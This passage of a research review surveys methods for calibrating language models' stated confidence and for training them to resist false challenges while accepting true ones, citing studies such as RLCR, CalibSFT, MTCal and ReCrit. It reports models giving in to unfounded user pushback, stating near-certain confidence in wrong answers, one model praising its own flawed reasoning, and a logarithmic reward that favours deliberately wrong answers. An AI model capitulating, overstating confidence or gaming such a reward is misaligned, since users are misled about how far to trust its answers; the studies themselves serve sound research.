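Another common scoring rule, the logarithmic score, is unbounded and can favor a deliberately wrong answer even when combined with the reward for correctness. An answer with a 60% chance of being correct, given with 60% confidence, earns an expected total of 0.6 + 0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4, or about −0.07. A deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence earns 0, which is more. Damani and colleagues show that the scoring rule has to be bounded, as the Brier score is.

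They trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs for two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed. They also tested whether asking the model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence as a number would work as well as changing the reward.

| Reward in training | Analyses its uncertainty | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | ECE, six other sets |
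|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | no | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Correctness only | yes | 62.3% | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Correctness and Brier penalty | no | 61.7% | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| Correctness and Brier penalty | yes | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The reward mattered far more than the written analysis. With the correctness-only reward and no analysis, accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA add up to 100%, so the model must have stated almost 100% confidence in nearly every answer. Its confidence distinguished correct from incorrect answers no better than chance (AUROC 0.50). With the Brier penalty and the analysis, AUROC rose to 0.69.

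Damani and colleagues say that ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards only correctness, hurts calibration, but the effect depends on the questions. On HotpotQA, expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.53 to 0.37 after this training, because accuracy rose by 23 points. On the six other datasets, where accuracy hardly changed, ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

Even with the Brier penalty, the model could be too confident in conflicting answers. When the researchers sampled several answers to an unfamiliar question and added up the model's confidence in each distinct one, the total often exceeded 100%, although at most one answer could be right. In a dispute, such a model might state high confidence in its own answer and then in the user's. The researchers did not test what happens when a user disputes an answer.

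### Getting a model to use low confidence values

Reinforcement learning can only reward confidence levels that the model tries. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* found that three open reasoning models stated confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses to mathematics problems, and mostly stated high confidence even when they were wrong.

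The update for each confidence level is proportional to how often the model uses it. If the model states level $c_i$ with probability $\pi_i$ and earns $u_i$ on average when it does, the gradient for that level's score $\eta_i$ is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i - J),$$

where $J$ is the average reward over all levels. Suppose an answer has a 40% chance of being right, and the model states either 40% or 95%. If it states 40% only one time in a hundred, the gradient in favour of 40% is about 0.003. If it states 40% half the time, the gradient is 0.076, about 25 times as large.

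After Qwen3-8B was trained with Damani and colleagues' reward, its accuracy was 39.1% lower on the harder MinervaMath problems than on MATH-500, but its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower.

CalibSFT, the remedy the paper proposes, is an extra stage of training by imitation before reinforcement learning. The model first answers each question 50 times. If it is right with frequency $s$, the target confidence for a response with correctness $z$ is

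$$c^* = \tfrac{1}{2}s + \tfrac{1}{2}z.$$

For a question the model gets right 30 times out of 50, the target confidence is 80% for a right answer and 30% for a wrong one. The average target across the 50 attempts is still 60%, the model's success rate. If the success rate alone were the target, right and wrong answers to the same question would have the same target, and confidence would be no help in telling which side of a dispute was right.

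About 61% of these targets were exactly 0% or 100%, so the researchers selected an equal number of responses for each target value. The model learned confidence from all selected responses but learned reasoning only from the correct ones, so it would not imitate its own mistakes.

They then trained Qwen3-8B with five reinforcement-learning methods that reward accurate confidence, with and without the extra stage. RLCR is Damani and colleagues' method. Eight of the 16 benchmarks were sets of mathematics problems, the subject the model trained on, and the other eight were sets of general questions.

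| Method | ECE, mathematics | With CalibSFT | ECE, general questions | With CalibSFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 0.145 | 0.086 | 0.312 | 0.182 |
| ReDoubt | 0.169 | 0.143 | 0.240 | 0.189 |
| CoCA | 0.200 | 0.185 | 0.241 | 0.189 |
| DCPO | 0.122 | 0.104 | 0.324 | 0.173 |
| C3RL | 0.281 | 0.144 | 0.480 | 0.174 |

AUROC also rose for every method on both groups of benchmarks, and average accuracy rose by 1 to 2 points. CalibSFT without reinforcement learning did worse. On the general questions, it reduced calibration error from 0.469 to 0.255, but AUROC fell from 0.657 to 0.612.

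A smaller model, Gemma 4 E2B, improved similarly. Even with CalibSFT, Qwen3-8B's calibration error on the general questions in the table remained between 0.17 and 0.19. No user disputed the model's answers, so the results don't show whether its wider range of confidence would persist if one did.

### Asking a fresh session to find flaws

Prompting can't change a model's behavior as thoroughly as training can, but it also works on closed models. Mei and colleagues had a model answer a question, then gave its reasoning to a new session of the same model and asked how likely the answer was to be right. The second session could not change the answer. Of the three prompts they tried, the mildest asked the model to think about the reasoning, the next asked it to identify the flaws, and the strictest also hid the first session's confidence.

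The method worked well on a question about when Jasper Johns commissioned a splash piece. The second session identified the first session's reliance on "inexact biographical guesses" and lowered the confidence in the wrong answer from 75% to 20%.

Across three difficult benchmarks, the two prompts that asked for flaws reduced average calibration error, while the mildest prompt slightly increased it. The improvement came from o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, mainly on SimpleQA, which tests obscure facts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet became more overconfident, and the share of its answers with 90% to 95% confidence nearly doubled.

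In one published example, o3-mini, Claude and DeepSeek R1 all got a chemistry question wrong. When all three were asked to identify flaws, o3-mini lowered its confidence from 95% to 75%, and DeepSeek R1 stayed at 95%. Claude's response praised its reasoning and raised its confidence from 90% to 95%.

The improvement might not reflect better judgement. A prompt that asks for flaws could lower confidence in right and wrong answers alike, which would reduce the calibration error of any overconfident model. Mei and colleagues did not report AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The strictest prompt slightly increased calibration error on StrategyQA, where the models were mostly right, as would happen if it lowered confidence regardless of correctness.

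A fresh session might still help in a dispute, because it could compare the model's answer with the user's without seeing the user insist. Mei and colleagues did not test this. They did not challenge the models, and the answers were fixed, so the models could neither give in nor correct themselves.

### Calibrating every turn of a conversation

MTCal, by contrast, is designed for conversations. It comes from Zhang and colleagues' study of calibration at each turn, and it adds a small neural network that computes a confidence score from the language model's activations without changing the model itself. To train the network, the researchers grouped answers by turn and token-probability confidence, and used each group's accuracy as the target for every answer in it.

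After one persuasive message, MTCal's calibration error on TriviaQA was 0.023 for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 0.264 for the length-adjusted token-probability score. It was also lower than the token-probability score's error for Qwen2.5 7B (0.031) and Gemma 2 9B (0.092). A network trained on TriviaQA worked nearly as well on two other question sets.

The Brier score improved much less, with Llama's falling only from 0.222 to 0.200 over all turns. Calibration error can account for very little of the remaining 0.200, so most of it must come from confidence scores that fail to separate right answers from wrong ones. This may be partly because right and wrong answers in the same group have the same training target.

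One published conversation shows how such a score could help a user. Llama named Henry IV as the first Lancastrian king, and its MTCal score rose from 0.65 to 0.75 as it kept that answer through two challenges. When it switched to Henry of Grosmont after a third challenge, the score fell to 0.44. The score is not the model's stated confidence, so a user would see it only if the developer displayed it.

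ConfChat uses the MTCal scores to choose the model's words. For each of the five most probable next tokens, it combines the token's probability $\hat{p}$ with its MTCal confidence $c$:

$$s = 0.4\,\hat{p} + 0.6\,c$$

After a challenge, ConfChat adds each token's score from the first turn to its new score. Suppose Canberra scored 0.76 and Sydney 0.26 when the model first named Australia's capital. After the user objects, Sydney scores 0.58 and Canberra 0.44. Based on the new scores alone, the model would choose Sydney, but the totals are 1.20 for Canberra and 0.84 for Sydney, so it stays with Canberra.

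ConfChat kept accuracy fairly stable over several rounds of challenges. It did better than both a prompt warning the model about malicious users and CARG, which writes confidence scores into the conversation.

However, the first answer gets the same advantage when it is wrong, so a user with good evidence against it would have to overcome that advantage. The researchers report only accuracy at each turn, not how often the model abandoned a correct answer or corrected a wrong one. Seven of their eight types of challenge only expressed doubt or criticism, and the eighth suggested an alternative answer without evidence, so a method that ignored every challenge would do well on this test.

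The experiments covered three chat models and conversations of up to five turns. For the calibration results, each conversation ended as soon as the model changed its answer, so those results don't show what would happen if the user kept arguing.

### Training models to resist false challenges and accept true ones

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) showed in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* why training models only to resist persuasion can fail. They had two small chat models debate trivia questions, with several possible replies at each step, and scored each reply by how many correct answers it led to. They then trained models to prefer the higher-scoring replies. One version learned only from examples of resisting false claims, another only from examples of accepting true ones, and a third from an equal mix.

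The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B on trivia before and after a user said, "I don't think so. Are you sure?"

| Training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 40.1% |
| Accepting only | 65.2% | 55.7% |
| Resisting only | 43.9% | 43.5% |
| Both | 73.2% | 73.4% |

The model trained only to resist challenges lost almost no accuracy when challenged, but its initial answers had become much less accurate, so the small drop alone is a misleading measure of success. Its results also varied widely between training runs.

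In a separate test, an opponent argued for misinformation over several rounds. The untrained model adopted the misinformation in 61% of cases, the version trained only to resist persuasion in 15%, and the balanced version in 23%. But the balanced version did better than the resisting-only version on a test that mixed true and false persuasion. Balanced training raised average accuracy on that test from 49% to 64% across three chat models.

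In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) found that balanced training doesn't always work. They challenged four models once, with either a suggested wrong answer or a note supporting the right one. Training Llama 3.1 8B to resist pressure on a fact-checking task reduced capitulations by 32.9 percentage points, but also reduced corrections by 53.7 points when the evidence came as a reference note and 48.9 points when it came as the user's own claim.

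The trade-off depended on the task. On questions about obscure facts, the same training reduced Llama's capitulations by 41.9 points and increased its corrections by about 10 points. Training on both kinds of example at once removed much of the trade-off, but in 7 of the 16 combinations of model and task, capitulations and corrections did not both improve.

The results for Qwen3-8B are the most relevant to reasoning models, although the study describes it only as an instruction-tuned model. Before training, it gave up about 17% of its right answers under pressure, the lowest share of the four models. Training it to resist pressure increased that share on all four tasks, by 4.5 to 17.4 percentage points.

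Ma and colleagues suggest that capitulation and correction rely on the same internal components. On one set of questions, at least 32 of the 50 neurons most involved in capitulation were also among the 50 most involved in correction. But they compared activations after a challenge with activations when there was no second message. Some of the overlap could therefore come from neurons that respond to any second message, even a neutral one.

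Lee offers the alternative explanation that capitulation and correction are hard to separate only when a model has no room to finish its reasoning. In Lee's experiments, suppressing one also suppressed the other when replies were short, but not when they were long. If this holds more widely, reasoning models should be easier to train than chat models that answer in a few words.

### Rewarding the change instead of the final answer

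Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ReCrit*, trained small reasoning models to handle criticism of their answers to science questions. After each answer, the model received one message that disputed the answer, asked for verification or expressed agreement, without saying what the right answer was. The reward depended on both the first and the second answer:

| First answer | Second answer | Reward |
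|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 1.0 |
| Right | Right | 0.6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | −0.1 |
| Right | Wrong | −1.0 |

These rewards favour keeping an answer unless another is clearly more likely. Suppose the first answer has probability $a$ of being right and an alternative has probability $b$. Switching earns more on average only when

$$1.1\,b > 1.6\,a,$$

so the alternative has to be about 45% more likely. If there are only two possible answers, the model should keep its own until its chance of being right drops below 41%. A reward for the final answer alone would favour switching at 50%.

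The next table shows the effect on Qwen3.5-9B, averaged over three sets of science questions. Each figure is a percentage of all questions, not just of those the model first got right or just of those it first got wrong. In the full system, a second model of the same size also reviewed the answers and chose the final one.

| Version | Corrections | Capitulations |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.8% | 2.7% |
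| Reward for the final answer only | 3.9% | 3.7% |
| ReCrit training, without the second model | 8.1% | 1.7% |
| Full system | 13.5% | 4.6% |

Rewarding only the final answer increased corrections and capitulations about equally, so accuracy after criticism barely changed. ReCrit training nearly tripled corrections, and capitulations fell slightly. The published percentages imply that the three sets had only about 620 questions in total, so the increase in corrections represents more than 30 answers, while the drop in capitulations represents about six and could be chance.

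The second model raised overall accuracy but brought capitulations back above their original level. Capitulation was severe for the smaller Qwen3.5-4B on biomedical questions, where the full system gave up 29% of its right answers and corrected 24% of its wrong ones. Accuracy still rose because about three quarters of the system's first answers were wrong, but a model that is usually right would lose accuracy at those rates.

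### Combining the two kinds of training

None of these studies tested whether reasoning models state accurate confidence after a challenge:

| Method | Reasoning models | Challenges | Corrections measured separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier-penalty reward | yes | none | no |
| CalibSFT | yes | none | no |
| Fresh-session review | yes | none | no |
| MTCal and ConfChat | no | repeated | no |
| Stengel-Eskin and colleagues' balanced training | no | single, and repeated for misinformation | yes |
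| Ma and colleagues' training | one model, reasoning use unclear | single | yes |
| ReCrit | yes | single | yes |

Of these methods, only MTCal has been evaluated on confidence after a challenge. It was tested on chat models, using a confidence score that the models don't state themselves.

The reward used by Damani and colleagues could, in principle, also apply to the reply after a challenge. A model would then earn the highest average reward by stating the confidence that Bayes' rule gives. In the earlier example, a model is 90% sure and a source that is right 70% of the time disagrees, so the model's confidence should fall to 79%. Keeping the answer and stating 79% would earn an average reward of 0.63, while switching would earn at most 0.04. If the model had started at 60%, keeping its answer would earn at most 0.15, while switching and stating 61% would earn 0.37.

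The same reward would therefore discourage both giving in to incorrect challenges and rejecting correct ones. But training would need a realistic mix of the two, because a model trained only on incorrect challenges would get the most reward by ignoring every challenge.
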